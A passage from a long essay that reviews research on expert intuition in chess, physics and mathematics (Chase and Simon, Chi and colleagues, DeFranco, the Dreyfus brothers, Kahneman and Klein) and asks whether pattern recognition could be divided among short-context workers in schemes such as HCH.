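1. A familiar pattern on the board brings a possible move to mind.
2. The master makes this move in his "mind's eye", an internal picture of the position that he can alter.
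3. He recognises patterns in the altered picture, just as he would on a real board.
4. These patterns suggest the next move, perhaps the opponent's reply, and the cycle continues.

On this account, players recognise patterns at every step of the search. A memory test on the starting position can't show which patterns a player recognises three moves later.

The reply is a sound reading of Chase and Simon, but the experiment is still a problem for the theory. A random position is still mostly random after three moves, so large familiar formations are unlikely to appear. The theory would have to rely on small patterns, such as forks, which a player might still recognise. The theory also becomes harder to refute if any advantage that a memory test doesn't explain can be attributed to unseen patterns deep in the search.

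Holding also objected that most of the chunks Chase and Simon found consist of pawns, which suggest few moves. Gobet and Simon answer that a player can tell from the pawns where the other pieces belong. For example, a knight often stands well in front of an enemy pawn that has no neighbouring pawns to defend it. Their answer is plausible to anyone who has read a chess manual, but advice about where a knight belongs is less specific than a rule that produces a move.

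Holding's SEEK theory is weakest at explaining fast play. He suggested that in fast games masters quickly identify a goal and then search selectively around it, but he did not explain how they identify the goal. Gobet and Simon, who are not neutral in this debate, argue that masters do so by recognition.

They also cite an experiment by Saariluoma, who gave players problems with both a short, unusual solution and a longer, stereotyped one. Players tended to choose the longer solution. Search alone does not easily explain this, since a player working through the possibilities in order of length would reach the short solution first. Familiar patterns seem to have drawn them to the longer one. The finding also shows that recognition can lead players away from the best move, and that search is a useful check on recognition.

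Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, measured how much this kind of checking helps. They gave players tactical problems and used a chess program to compare the move each player first favoured with the one they chose after deliberating. The final moves were better on both easy and hard problems, and both experts and weaker players benefited. eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) contrasted the study with popular books that recommend trusting intuition, and took it to show that people are better off thinking.

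For tactical chess, that seems right. But a benefit from deliberation doesn't show that search separates experts from others. To find out, one would want to compare an expert's first idea with a weaker player's final choice. The type of problem matters too, because a tactical problem with a clear best move rewards calculation. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) tested players on both tactical positions and strategic ones, which call for a longer-term plan. Less skilled players were more vulnerable in the tactical positions, especially when short of time.

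### Measuring how far people plan

Players' reports are an unreliable guide to how far ahead they look, and chess is too complicated for precise models of individual players. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) therefore used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, so nobody can play it from memory.

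Their computer model of a player first gives a position s a rough value, which in simplified form is

V(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + noise.

Each f counts how often a feature appears, such as three pieces lined up, and each w is the weight the player gives it. The model looks ahead along the most promising line, drops moves that seem poor, and sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do. Its planning depth is the length of the best line it has found for both sides. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to each person's moves to estimate how deeply that person was planning and how often they overlooked a feature.

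Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents and improved by about 90 rating points on average. Deeper planning accounted for an estimated 36 of these points, and overlooking fewer features accounted for 46. The players did not get better at judging how much each feature was worth, and slight changes in those judgments lowered their ratings by about 7 points. The remaining points are unexplained, and the margins of error are too wide to say whether planning or attention contributed more.

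Planning depth also increased among 1,000 people who each played at least 100 games on a phone app. As they gained experience, they overlooked fewer features and, unlike the laboratory group, improved their weights, which had started out worse than that group's.

The results are clear evidence that people can get better partly by looking further ahead. But noticing the features on the board, which is much closer to recognition than to search, contributed at least as much to the estimated gain. Stronger players were also better at reconstructing the features that the model uses. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that a better grasp of these features lets a player evaluate more positions in the same time and so plan further ahead, which would make better recognition one cause of deeper search.

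In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. With more time, they planned deeper but did not play any better. According to the model, players also overlooked more features on the board when they had the most time, which cancelled the benefit of deeper planning.

These findings don't settle the question for chess. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) describes four-in-a-row as relatively simple, and van Opheusden and colleagues expect that experts in chess or Go also rely on knowledge of less obvious features, which takes long experience or teaching to acquire. Five sessions of four-in-a-row give players very little time to build a pattern library. The experiment is most informative about early learning, when everyone can see the relevant patterns but not everyone notices them in time.

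### Networks that play without a search tree

Researchers can remove search from a chess program and see how much skill remains. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They used Stockfish, a conventional chess program, to score the legal moves in each position from ten million human games. They then trained a neural network with 270 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it learns, to predict these scores. To choose a move, the network scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without trying out any replies.

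It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the chess website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, though its rating against other programs was much lower. A program with a large learned store can therefore play very well without explicit search during the game. But its training data, like that of AlphaGo Zero's network, came from an enormous amount of search, in this case done beforehand by Stockfish.

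A chess program may also look ahead without using a search tree. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, another chess program, with its usual search switched off. They altered the network's internal activity at one square at a time to see how its choice of move changed. In positions with a single clear best line, altering the activity at the squares of later moves in that line had an unusually large effect on the choice of first move. A simple classifier could also predict the best move two turns ahead from the internal activity alone, with 92 per cent accuracy. The network seems to work out part of the continuation within a single pass.

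Diogo Cruz extended this work in 2025, finding that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers more than one line of play. How far ahead it looks varies greatly between positions.

These networks are not models of a human master, and Jenner and colleagues chose positions in which look-ahead was likely to show. But their result weakens one step in the argument from blitz, the inference that a player, human or machine, who answers quickly has not looked ahead. A trained system can do some looking ahead so quickly, and with so little outward sign, that it looks the same as recognition to an observer.

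### How much recognition explains

No experiment divides chess skill into a percentage for recognition and a percentage for search, and the two are probably too closely connected for such a figure to mean much. There is better evidence about particular differences in skill. In position A, grandmasters and experts searched about the same amount, and differed almost entirely in which moves they thought of and how well they judged them. Kasparov's 100 points are roughly the least that search was worth to him, because he could still search a little at each board. A difference of 100 points is enough to decide who is world champion, but it is a small part of the gap between a grandmaster and an expert.

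So recognition probably explains most of the gap between a master and a good amateur, and search matters more between players with similar knowledge of patterns. This is a problem for a team that hopes to replace that knowledge with more searching. Its members could each take one line of play, but someone would still have to think of the bishop capture and judge whether the position at the end of the line is good. In position A, five experts with years of practice couldn't do this.

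## How mathematicians recognise types of problem

A chess master recognises arrangements of pieces, but a mathematics problem usually comes as a few sentences, and two problems that share almost no words can have the same solution. If mathematicians have a pattern library, its entries are probably types of problem, each tied to a method. Psychologists call such an entry a problem schema.

In 1977, Hinsley, Hayes and Simon (the Simon of the chess studies) read algebra word problems slowly to college students. VanLehn reports in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (1988) that more than half of the students decided what type of problem it was after hearing less than a fifth of the text. One student, after hearing only the words "A river steamer", expected "one of those river things with upstream, downstream, and still water".

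VanLehn gives an example of what a student with the right schema knows. A steamer travels downstream for 12 hours, turns round and travels upstream for 12 hours, and is then still 72 miles from its dock. How fast is the current? If the boat's speed is b and the current's is c, the two distances are 12(b + c) and 12(b − c), so

12(b + c) − 12(b − c) = 24c = 72,

and the current flows at 3 miles an hour. The boat's speed drops out. Someone who tackled river problems in full generality would set up six equations in nine unknowns and expect to need three known quantities, but this problem supplies only two. A student with the schema knows that equal times are the thing to look for, and that subtracting one distance from the other will do the rest. The schema works much like a chess template.

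The student who reacted to the steamer was going by the story, though. This works in school algebra because textbook writers keep using boats for the same few kinds of problem. To find out whether people recognise anything deeper, researchers need problems in which the story doesn't indicate which method to use.

### Surface structure and deep structure

The best-known study of this kind is about physics. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook problems on cards to eight advanced PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked the students to group the problems by how they would solve them. The students had no pencil and paper, so they could not work the problems out first.

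Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, and made nearly the same piles when they sorted the cards again. But the two groups sorted very differently, and shared only five of the 20 categories that came up more than once. All eight undergraduates put two problems about rotating discs in the same pile, and seven did the same with two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight PhD students paired problems that looked nothing alike but both depended on the conservation of energy, and six made a similar pair for Newton's second law, F = ma.

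Chi and colleagues define the surface structure of a problem as the objects in it, the physics terms it mentions and the way the objects are arranged. Its deep structure is the physical law that solves it. The difference is easiest to see in a pair of problems, of which only the first is based on theirs:

- A block of mass M falls from a height X onto a spring of stiffness k. How far does the spring compress at most?
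- The same block sits at rest on the same spring. How far does its weight compress the spring?

The surface structure is almost identical. When the block is at rest, its weight balances the push of the spring, so Mg = kx, where g is the strength of gravity and x is the compression. A falling block is still moving when it reaches that point, and it keeps going. The law to use is the conservation of energy, which says that the energy the block loses in falling equals the energy stored in the spring:

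Mg(X + x) = ½kx².

One of the beginners in the study, who had earned an A in a basic mechanics course, thought aloud about the falling block. The block made him think of gravity and the spring made him think of the spring's force, so he set the two forces equal. This gives x = Mg/k, which is the right answer for the block at rest but at most half the right answer for the falling one. The formula doesn't include the height of the fall.

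A physicist who read the same problem piece by piece thought of conservation of energy as soon as she learned that the block was falling from a height. She then checked whether the problem had a definite end point and found that it did, the point of maximum compression. On average, she named her first candidate law after reading a fifth of a problem.

In a second set of 20 problems, Chi and colleagues varied the objects and the laws separately. A beginner sorted these entirely by surface structure. He labelled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because their wording was about energy, although the main law in both was conservation of momentum. A physics professor, who had already spent time considering how to solve each problem, sorted them by law with one exception. A fourth-year undergraduate grouped problems by law but then split the force problems according to the objects in them. This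 suggests that people come to see deep structure gradually, though the evidence comes from only one person at each level.

Unlike the chess recall experiments, the physics study also provides some direct evidence about responses. Chi and colleagues gave two experts and two beginners labels such as "inclined plane" and asked them to talk for three minutes about problems of that type. One beginner listed the angle, the mass and height of the block, and the friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. An expert began with the two laws that might apply and the conditions for using each. When Chi and colleagues rewrote these answers as rules of the form "if this, then do that", the experts' rules led to methods for solving the problem, while the beginners' led at most to a search for some quantity, such as the mass.

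The experts relied on words in the problem that beginners also noticed, but inferred different things from them. In a separate test, eight beginners and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was. The graduate students circled fewer words, and the beginners had circled nearly all of those too. The experts inferred, for example, that a problem compared a "before" with an "after", or that no outside force was acting. Problems often leave such things unstated, so a list of telltale words would probably not help a beginner much.

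The PhD students took longer over the first sort than the undergraduates, at about 45 seconds a problem compared with 30. This fits poorly with the idea that experts simply see the type at a glance. Chi and colleagues suggest that the PhD students had to process each problem more deeply to find the law behind it. Judging by this result and by the physicist who guessed a law after a fifth of the text, experts seem to form a first idea quickly and then check it more slowly, much as in chess.

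The contrast between experts and beginners is also less reliable than its fame suggests. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, report that attempts to replicate the study by Chi and colleagues frequently fail, because the result depends heavily on which problems the researchers choose. Beginners can also recognise deep structure. In the algebra experiments of *Enhancing Students' Comprehension of the Conceptual Structure of Algebra Word Problems*, students with no special instruction judged that one problem would help them solve another if the two shared a conceptual structure, whereas having similar equations made no such difference. The finding of Chi and colleagues is best taken as a tendency that appears strongly with some sets of problems.

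### A month of training

PhD students may be more talented than undergraduates as well as more experienced, and talented people may see deep structure from the start. Schoenfeld and Herrmann controlled for this in *Problem Perception and Knowledge Structure in Expert and Novice Mathematical Problem Solvers* (1982) by following the same students through a month-long intensive course in mathematical problem solving.

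The students sorted mathematics problems by similarity before and after the course, and experts sorted them too. A cluster analysis then placed problems close together if people tended to put them in the same pile. Schoenfeld and Herrmann report that before the course, the students grouped the problems by the words and objects in them. Afterwards they grouped them more by the principles or methods needed to solve them, and their groupings were closer to the experts'.

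Talent can't explain a change in the same people over a month. Practice at sorting probably can't explain much of it either, because the physics students made nearly the same piles the second time. But a course on methods of solution also teaches students that methods are what count, so some of the change may have come from a new idea of what makes two problems "similar" rather than a better ability to spot the method.

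A month was enough, whereas chess masters need a decade, probably because a set of teaching problems contains few types. Three laws covered all 20 problems in the second physics set. The sorting studies therefore suggest what an entry in a mathematician's library might look like, but they give no estimate of the number of entries to compare with the estimated 50,000 chunks for a chess master.

### When knowledge of the subject is not enough

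A student who has never met the law of cosines can't recognise a problem that calls for it. Professional mathematicians have met it, but DeFranco (1996) doubted that everyone with a PhD in mathematics would do well on problems that need only elementary tools. He pointed out that psychologists had come to call people experts if they knew a great deal about a field, whether or not they were good at solving unfamiliar problems in it.

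DeFranco's pilot study, with eight PhD mathematicians, was disappointing. Many failed to solve the problems, and many did not keep track of their own progress in the way that Schoenfeld had described in good problem solvers. At Schoenfeld's suggestion, DeFranco tried again with two groups of eight men, which Selden and Selden describe in a survey of research on problem solving. The members of the first group had national or international reputations. Between them they had published 836 articles and received 12 honorary degrees, and they included presidents and vice-presidents of the American Mathematical Society and the Mathematical Association of America. The members of the second group were also professional mathematicians with PhDs, and had published 132 articles in total.

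Each man worked on four problems and could take as long as he needed. The eminent mathematicians succeeded in 29 of their 32 attempts, and the others in 7 of 32.

One problem was to prove that if a side of a triangle is shorter than the average of the other two sides, then the angle opposite it is smaller than the average of the other two angles. Here is one way to do it. The angles add up to 180°, so an angle A is smaller than the average of the others exactly when it is below 60°, which is the same as saying that cos A is greater than ½. If a is the side opposite A, and b and c are the other two, the law of cosines gives

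cos A = (b² + c² − a²)/(2bc).

Because a is less than (b + c)/2, the top of this fraction is greater than (3b² + 3c² − 2bc)/4. That quantity is at least bc, because b² + c² is at least 2bc. The fraction is therefore greater than ½.

Every step uses school mathematics. The hard part is noticing that a statement about averages comes down to a statement about 60°, and that the law of cosines is a good tool for proving it. Some mathematicians in each group couldn't remember a fact of this kind when they wanted it, but this held back only the less eminent men.

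DeFranco concluded that both groups were experts in mathematics but that only the eminent group were experts in solving problems. He focused particularly on what Schoenfeld called control, the decisions about which approach to pursue and when to give it up. The eminent mathematicians made good control decisions in 22 of their 32 attempts, though their route was sometimes indirect. The others rarely pursued the fruitless approaches typical of students, but in 17 attempts they failed to make use of what they knew.

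A gap of 29 to 7 is very large, even for such small groups and so few problems, but its cause is less clear. DeFranco chose the groups by their achievements, so they may also have differed in general ability or in how much time they had spent on puzzles like these. Better control is one possible explanation. Another is that the eminent men had a richer pattern library, with more links from situations to theorems rather than more theorems. For example, someone may know the law of cosines but lack the pattern that should bring it to mind here.

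On either explanation, the knowledge that comes with a PhD was not enough. This is discouraging for a team of short-context workers who rely mainly on textbooks, because being able to look up any theorem gives them, at best, the knowledge of the mathematicians who solved 7 problems out of 32.

### From known types to discovery

All of these problems had known solutions. To sort a textbook problem, a person only has to match it to a type they already know. A research mathematician may need a type of argument that nobody has named, and then there is no stored pattern to match. Selden and Selden note that 1980s studies of experts and beginners often used textbook problems, with teachers or graduate students as the experts, so they provide evidence about routine problem solving but very little about discovery.

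Recognition could still play a part in discovery. A new proof, like an unfamiliar chess position, may be a new combination of familiar patterns. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré described his own insights in roughly this way, as discovering an "unsuspected kinship" between facts that people had long known but believed to be unrelated. But noticing a kinship for the first time differs from matching a problem to a stored type, and it's unclear how much the first skill depends on the second.

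Most evidence about discovery comes from mathematicians' own accounts. Poincaré recalled that one idea came to him as he stepped onto a bus, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to it. In 1945 his colleague Jacques Hadamard argued that mathematical creation has four stages: hard preparatory work, incubation (when the mathematician puts the problem aside), sudden illumination, and verification.

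Sriraman (2004), in *The Characteristics of Mathematical Creativity*, interviewed five mathematicians at an American research university to see whether this model still applied. Four were full professors who had been mathematicians for more than 30 years. Three of the five described experiences that fit the model. One was working on a thesis and sat back on a Saturday night to think about the problem again, "and ping! There it was". Of the other two, one credited divine inspiration and a refusal to give up, and the other credited chance.

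These interviews are useful because they cover real research, but they are weak evidence for the model. Sriraman designed the questions around it, and people who remember a breakthrough can easily leave out the small steps that led to it. His summaries also omit some differences. He reports that all five worked on several problems at once, but one told him "I must simply think on one thing and not switch so much".

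One mathematician said that a colleague's comment can suddenly provide the answer, although the same comment would have seemed ordinary a month earlier: "You have to be ready for it." On this account, what a mathematician can recognise depends on recent weeks of work on the problem as well as years of training, and a worker who starts fresh every fifteen minutes would have neither.

#### Six mathematicians at the blackboard

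Researchers can avoid relying on memory by watching mathematicians while they think. Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights*, analysed videos of six mathematicians working alone at blackboards and thinking aloud. *Mathematical insights as novel connections* (Tabatabaeian, Deluna and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, describes them as students completing their PhDs. Each tried to prove two statements from the Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest in which the median score is usually zero or one out of 120. The 12 sessions lasted about four hours in total.

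One of the problems illustrates what the mathematicians had to see. The task is to show that among any twelve numbers between 1 and 12, some three are the sides of an acute triangle, one whose angles are all below 90°. A short solution starts with the numbers in increasing order. Three lengths form an acute triangle exactly when the squares of the two shorter ones add up to more than the square of the longest. If no three of the numbers formed an acute triangle, each square from the third onward would be at least the sum of the two squares before it. The first two squares are greater than 1, so the next ones would be greater than 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. These are the Fibonacci numbers, and the twelfth is 144, so the largest square would exceed 144, which is impossible because all the numbers are below 12.

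A mathematician who knows the Fibonacci numbers may recognise them as soon as the squares are in order. The proof is surprising, but its central pattern has been known for centuries.

One researcher went through the videos and noted every time a mathematician's attention moved from one piece of writing on the board to another, going by gaze, gestures, speech and chalk. Another marked each moment when someone expressed an insight aloud, such as "aha" or "oh, I see". There were 24 of these. Tabatabaeian and colleagues then measured how unpredictable each shift of attention was by its surprisal,

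h = −log₂ P,

where P is the probability of that shift, judging from the mathematician's previous 60 seconds at the board. A shift that was certain to happen has a surprisal of 0, and one with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3. One woman rarely moved from a line she had drawn to a triangle on the far side of the board. About thirty seconds before an insight, she did exactly that, with a surprisal of 3.16.

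On average, surprisal was 1.23 just before an insight, 1.25 just after it and 1.07 the rest of the time. It began to rise more than two minutes before the mathematician spoke, and fell sharply afterwards. The researchers shuffled the order of each person's shifts 500 times and seldom found as large an increase, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The idea for this measure came from ecology, where a lake or forest may fluctuate more as it approaches a sudden change. Tabatabaeian and colleagues built a simple simulation in which a mathematician's understanding is a single number from 0, total misconception, to 1. One force pulls the number back towards the original misconception while another pushes it up. As the upward force grows, the confused state becomes less stable until it disappears and understanding jumps. The simulated mathematician's behaviour becomes less predictable before the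 jump. The simulation makes the hypothesis precise, but the researchers do not offer it as a realistic model of how people think.

The effect is small. Converted back to probabilities, the averages give a typical shift a chance of about 43 per cent before an insight, compared with 48 per cent at other times. Times Higher Education's *Scientists show signs of 'eureka moments' before they happen* (2025) presented the finding as evidence that such moments can be anticipated, but this is true only on average. A difference this small would be a poor guide to when a particular mathematician was about to have an idea.

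It's also unclear what caused the change. According to Scientific American's *Scientists See 'Eureka' Moments in Mathematicians' Chalkboard Writings*, an idea that was already forming may have led the mathematicians to connect different parts of the board, or they may have become frustrated, looked for new connections and found the idea that way. Recognition would come early in the first case and only after a kind of search in the second. Cristopher Moore, a mathematician and physicist who was not involved in the study, said he would like to see the method combined with detailed interviews about what the mathematicians were thinking.

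An "aha" is a feeling, and the idea that prompts it may be wrong. Still, in *Now I Get It!*, Barot, Chevalier and colleagues (2024) taught 56 people how the idea of a straight line extends to curved surfaces, and the eureka moments that 34 of them reported were associated with better learning. But the participants were learning a concept that mathematicians had worked out long before, so a flash of insight doesn't show that someone has discovered something new.

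As evidence about discovery, the blackboard study has the opposite weakness to Sriraman's interviews. It recorded thinking as it happened, but the problems came from a competition and took less than an hour. According to the 2022 version, only 3.5 per cent of the mathematicians' actions at the board in the minute before an insight introduced something new, compared with 7.4 per cent when no insight was near. They were mostly connecting things they had already written, all of which were in front of the same person at the same time.

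## What it means to say that intuition cannot be divided

Experts often describe their best ideas as Sriraman's mathematician did, as something that simply arrives. If the expert can't name any steps, there seems to be nothing to hand out to separate workers. But the claim that intuition can't be divided could mean any of three things:

- Intuition is unreportable: the expert cannot say how the answer came.
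- It is unsplittable: nobody can break the act of recognition into subproblems for separate workers.
- It is unteachable in words: the expert cannot pass the ability on by speech or writing.

If recognition can't be split, workers with short contexts can't share it. If it can't be taught in words, no text can make up for the pattern library they lack. An intuition that experts can't report is not in itself a problem for these workers. But this is the easiest of the three properties to confirm, so people tend to treat it as evidence for the other two.

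### How the three come apart

Simon points out in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992) that we recognise a friend without knowing which features we used, and can't describe them well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out. Yet a program can recognise things with simple rules of the form "if these features are present, bring up this information". Chess masters likewise almost never mention chunks, but a discrimination net finds them by simple tests, such as whether a white pawn stands on f2. Someone who has never played chess could carry out any one of these tests. The net shows that an ability can be divided even if the people who have it can't explain how they do it, though it doesn't show that a master's brain works this way.

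A skill that experts can't at first describe may also be teachable in words. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it. Researchers then questioned them about particular cases and identified a range of cues, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After confirming the findings with nurses at another hospital, researchers wrote a course for new nurses. Kahneman and Klein give no figures for how much the course helped, so the case is stronger evidence that people can put the cues into words than that they can teach the whole skill that way.

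Birdwatching is an example of the reverse. In a thought experiment in Chudnoff's *In Search of Intuition*, an expert shows a beginner how to identify an American robin by its orange breast, greyish back, slightly darker head, white spots around the eyes and white patch on the lower belly. The beginner sees all of these and agrees that the bird is a robin. But Chudnoff argues that it won't look like a robin to him, as it does to the expert, until he has seen many more. The expert can list the markings, and five workers could check one each, but the beginner doesn't learn to see the bird as the expert does by hearing the list. A team of workers may not need to see it that way if they only have to name the bird.

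A real ability that people can report and teach but cannot divide among workers is harder to find, though an invented case comes close. The reader of a detective novel works out that the gardener is the murderer, because his alibi in chapter 2 depends on a train that, according to chapter 19, doesn't run on Sundays. She can say how she knew, and she can teach the method, which is to check every alibi against the rest of the book. But if twenty people each read one chapter and write a short summary, the person with chapter 2 has no reason to mention the train.

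Dividing the novel by chapter fails, but it might work to have some workers list every statement about times and places while others compare the lists, if someone thinks of organising it this way. In the strictest sense, anything a computer can do can be split, because a program is already a series of small steps. Factored cognition depends on whether workers could find a split and handle the pieces.

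### Simon and the Dreyfus brothers

Simon defines intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". He imagines asking an expert cook how long a dish should stay in the oven. She answers promptly, then adds that she has no systematic rules and just uses her intuition. On Simon's account, a cue in the situation gives her access to information in her memory, and that information contains the answer. He compares an expert's memory to an indexed encyclopedia. The cook knows the answer but can't observe herself retrieving it.

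Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, thought that this account got experts wrong. Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, illustrates their view with someone learning to drive:

1. The novice follows rules that ignore the context, such as changing to second gear when the speedometer needle points to 10.
2. The advanced beginner also goes by the sound of the engine, which he has learned from examples because no list of features captures it.
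3. The competent driver has to choose what to pay attention to. Leaving a motorway on a curve, he attends to his speed, works out whether it is too high and decides what to do about it.
4. The proficient driver feels at once that he is going too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake.
5. The expert's foot simply comes off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount.

Learners rely on rules in the early stages of a skill, but according to Dreyfus, an expert in a normal situation "does not calculate" or even think. He argues that any skill involves more situations than anyone could name or define, so no teacher can list what to do in all of them.

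Some of this is surprisingly close to Simon's view. Dreyfus proposes that the expert's brain gradually divides situations that once seemed alike into subclasses, each with its own response, which could also describe how a discrimination net grows. He also cites an estimate of about 100,000 types of position for an expert chess player. Dreyfus and Simon disagree about whether recognition has parts. The Dreyfus brothers argued that a player stores a chess position as "an unanalyzable whole", not as a set of features.

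If they were right about this, recognition could not be divided. But their account of what it is like to be an expert supports only the weaker claim that experts can't report how they act. They called expert action "arational", which they defined as action without *conscious* analytic decomposition and recombination. The brain might still be combining parts unconsciously.

#### The test on chess

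The brothers' best-known chess evidence is an experiment with Julio Kaplan, an international master. He played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard at about one a second, and he more than held his own against a slightly weaker master over a series of games. The brothers concluded that he could play well with no attention to spare for analysis.

Gobet and Chassy, who compare the two theories with their own extension of template theory in *Expertise and Intuition* (2009), aren't convinced by this experiment. The brothers don't say how far apart the two players were in strength, or whether Kaplan played differently when he wasn't adding. A larger and better controlled study by Trevor Robbins and colleagues found that a second task of this demanding kind made players choose substantially worse moves, though it used tactical positions, where calculation matters most. Even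 if Kaplan did play entirely by intuition, the experiment can't show whether what he recognised had parts, because Simon's theory would also predict that a master can play well by recognition alone.

Recall experiments are more informative about parts. Gobet's program CHREST reproduces masters' slight advantage on random boards by recognising small local patterns. It's unclear how a theory of whole positions could explain the advantage, since a random board has no familiar whole. Masters also look around the board in short fixations, averaging 260 milliseconds, compared with 272 in the simulation. Gobet and Chassy take this as evidence that players build their picture of a position bit by bit.

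The brothers had a good objection to Simon, however. A position contains several chunks, and each may suggest a different move, so Simon needs to explain how the player settles on one. Gobet and Peter Jansen's program CHUMP chooses by a kind of vote. It learns from master games which moves go with which patterns, then combines the number of recognised chunks that favour a move with the number of times the move was played with those patterns. CHUMP shows that a program can choose a move by combining separate local recognitions, but it could not look ahead, and it played badly. It did better in positions that call for general judgement than in tactical ones.

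Gobet and Chassy also agree with the brothers that strong players sometimes perceive the whole board as a single unit. In template theory, this unit is a large template the player has built from smaller chunks. Gobet and Chassy conclude that expert intuition can be holistic while the mechanisms behind it are local. They are defending their own theory, and its computer model, CHREST, is much better at imitating how people remember positions than at choosing moves. Still, CHREST is a working model in which a whole arises from parts, and the brothers never produced a comparable model of an unanalysable whole.

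Hubert Dreyfus's predictions about machines have fared badly. He argued that programs relying on search could not reach expert level at chess, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. In 1992 he wrote that research on neural networks was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail". That prediction also looks wrong now that a Google DeepMind network has reached grandmaster level without a search tree.

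In another way, that network fits the brothers' picture of an expert. Nobody gave it rules of strategy, and what it learned is spread over 270 million numbers, few of which are likely to mean anything to a chess player. Its calculation can also be literally divided, since a crowd with pocket calculators could share out the multiplications. But nobody in the crowd would be answering a question about chess, and the crowd would still need all the numbers the network learned in training. Dividing the calculation this way doesn't show that people could divide the problem into questions they understand.

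The two sides were still arguing in 2018. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, complained that Gobet had caricatured the brothers as denying that experts ever search. They quoted a 1986 passage in which a master examines sequences of moves and then judges the resulting positions intuitively. Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, answered that the brothers had also written that an expert's deliberation doesn't require calculation. He added that all of de Groot's published transcripts contain search, even those for position A, which several players found familiar.

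Gobet has the stronger argument on normal positions, where the brothers said that experts don't calculate at all. But the passage from 1986 is very close to Chase and Simon's own account of search in the mind's eye. Both sides accept that much of an expert's skill is fast, takes years to acquire and is hard to put into words. They disagree about whether it has parts, and the chess evidence favours Simon's view that it does.

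### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called what people know but cannot fully tell "tacit knowledge". Drawing on Polanyi, Klein (2015) writes in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making* that expertise consists mainly of tacit knowledge, which includes the ability to make fine perceptual distinctions, recognise patterns and judge whether a case is typical. He describes this knowledge as hard to articulate and often unavailable to consciousness.

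Polanyi's idea most directly supports the claim that intuition is unreportable. It also gives some support to the claim that intuition is unteachable in words, through a distinction between rules and maxims that Stuart Dreyfus takes from him. A beginner can follow a rule, but a maxim helps only someone who already understands something of the field. "Attack a weakened king's side" is a chess maxim. A worker who can't tell a weakened king's side from a sound one can't use it, and according to Dreyfus no precise definition exists to help him. Players learn to recognise a weakened king's side from examples.

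How much people can learn from words therefore depends on what they already recognise. Klein describes a class of 15 to 20 Navy pilots, one of whom told the others how he had lost all electrical power soon after taking off at night and still managed to land on his aircraft carrier. The others questioned him about what he could have tried. They agreed that they learned more about the electrical system this way than from memorising a wiring diagram. This was only their impression, but they evidently learned a lot from the discussion, and people who had never flown would have learned much less.

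An expert can also pass on a single intuition in words without passing on the ability behind it. In another of Chudnoff's examples, a physicist explains to a beginner why one problem about an inclined plane calls for Newton's laws and another for the conservation of energy. The two problems then look different to the beginner too, but he may need help again with the next pair. Kahneman and Klein make a similar point about Bobby Fischer and Kasparov, who recognised patterns that other grandmasters couldn't see on their own. Weaker players could still recognise that such an intuition was right once someone led them through it.

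This helps debate more than HCH, whose workers have to think of the idea themselves. None of it suggests that recognition cannot be divided. A maxim may be useless to a beginner even if a machine could test for a weakened king's side in a hundred small steps.

### When an intuition deserves trust

If experts can't report how they reached a judgement, people need some other reason to believe it. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein much of his studying experts whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree, but agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

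Klein's main example is the commander of a firefighting crew, who has no time to draw up a list of options. Klein and two colleagues expected commanders to compare just two courses of action. They found that most considered only one, and described the process as a recognition-primed decision:

1. The commander recognises what kind of situation it is, and a plausible course of action comes to mind.
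2. He imagines carrying it out, to see whether it would work here.
3. If it would, he does it. If he finds a flaw, he tries to modify the plan.
4. If he can't easily fix it, he turns to the next most plausible option and imagines that one.

Like chess players, fire commanders recognize a promising option and then check it with a short search. A commander could ask someone else to think through the consequences of a plan, but he would find it much harder to delegate coming up with the plan. Fires meet both conditions fairly well, since a building usually gives some sign that it is about to collapse and commanders often have more than ten years of experience. The evidence that commanders choose well is less exact than a chess rating, because this kind of research usually identifies experts by their reputation among colleagues.

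Share prices and long-term political events fail the first condition, according to Kahneman and Klein. If public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician had an apparent gift for telling which patients were about to develop typhoid, but he was infecting them by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients. His confidence did not reflect skill, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is generally an unreliable sign of a valid intuition. They recommend judging an intuition by the environment and the expert's history of learning in it, both of which one could also examine for a trained model.

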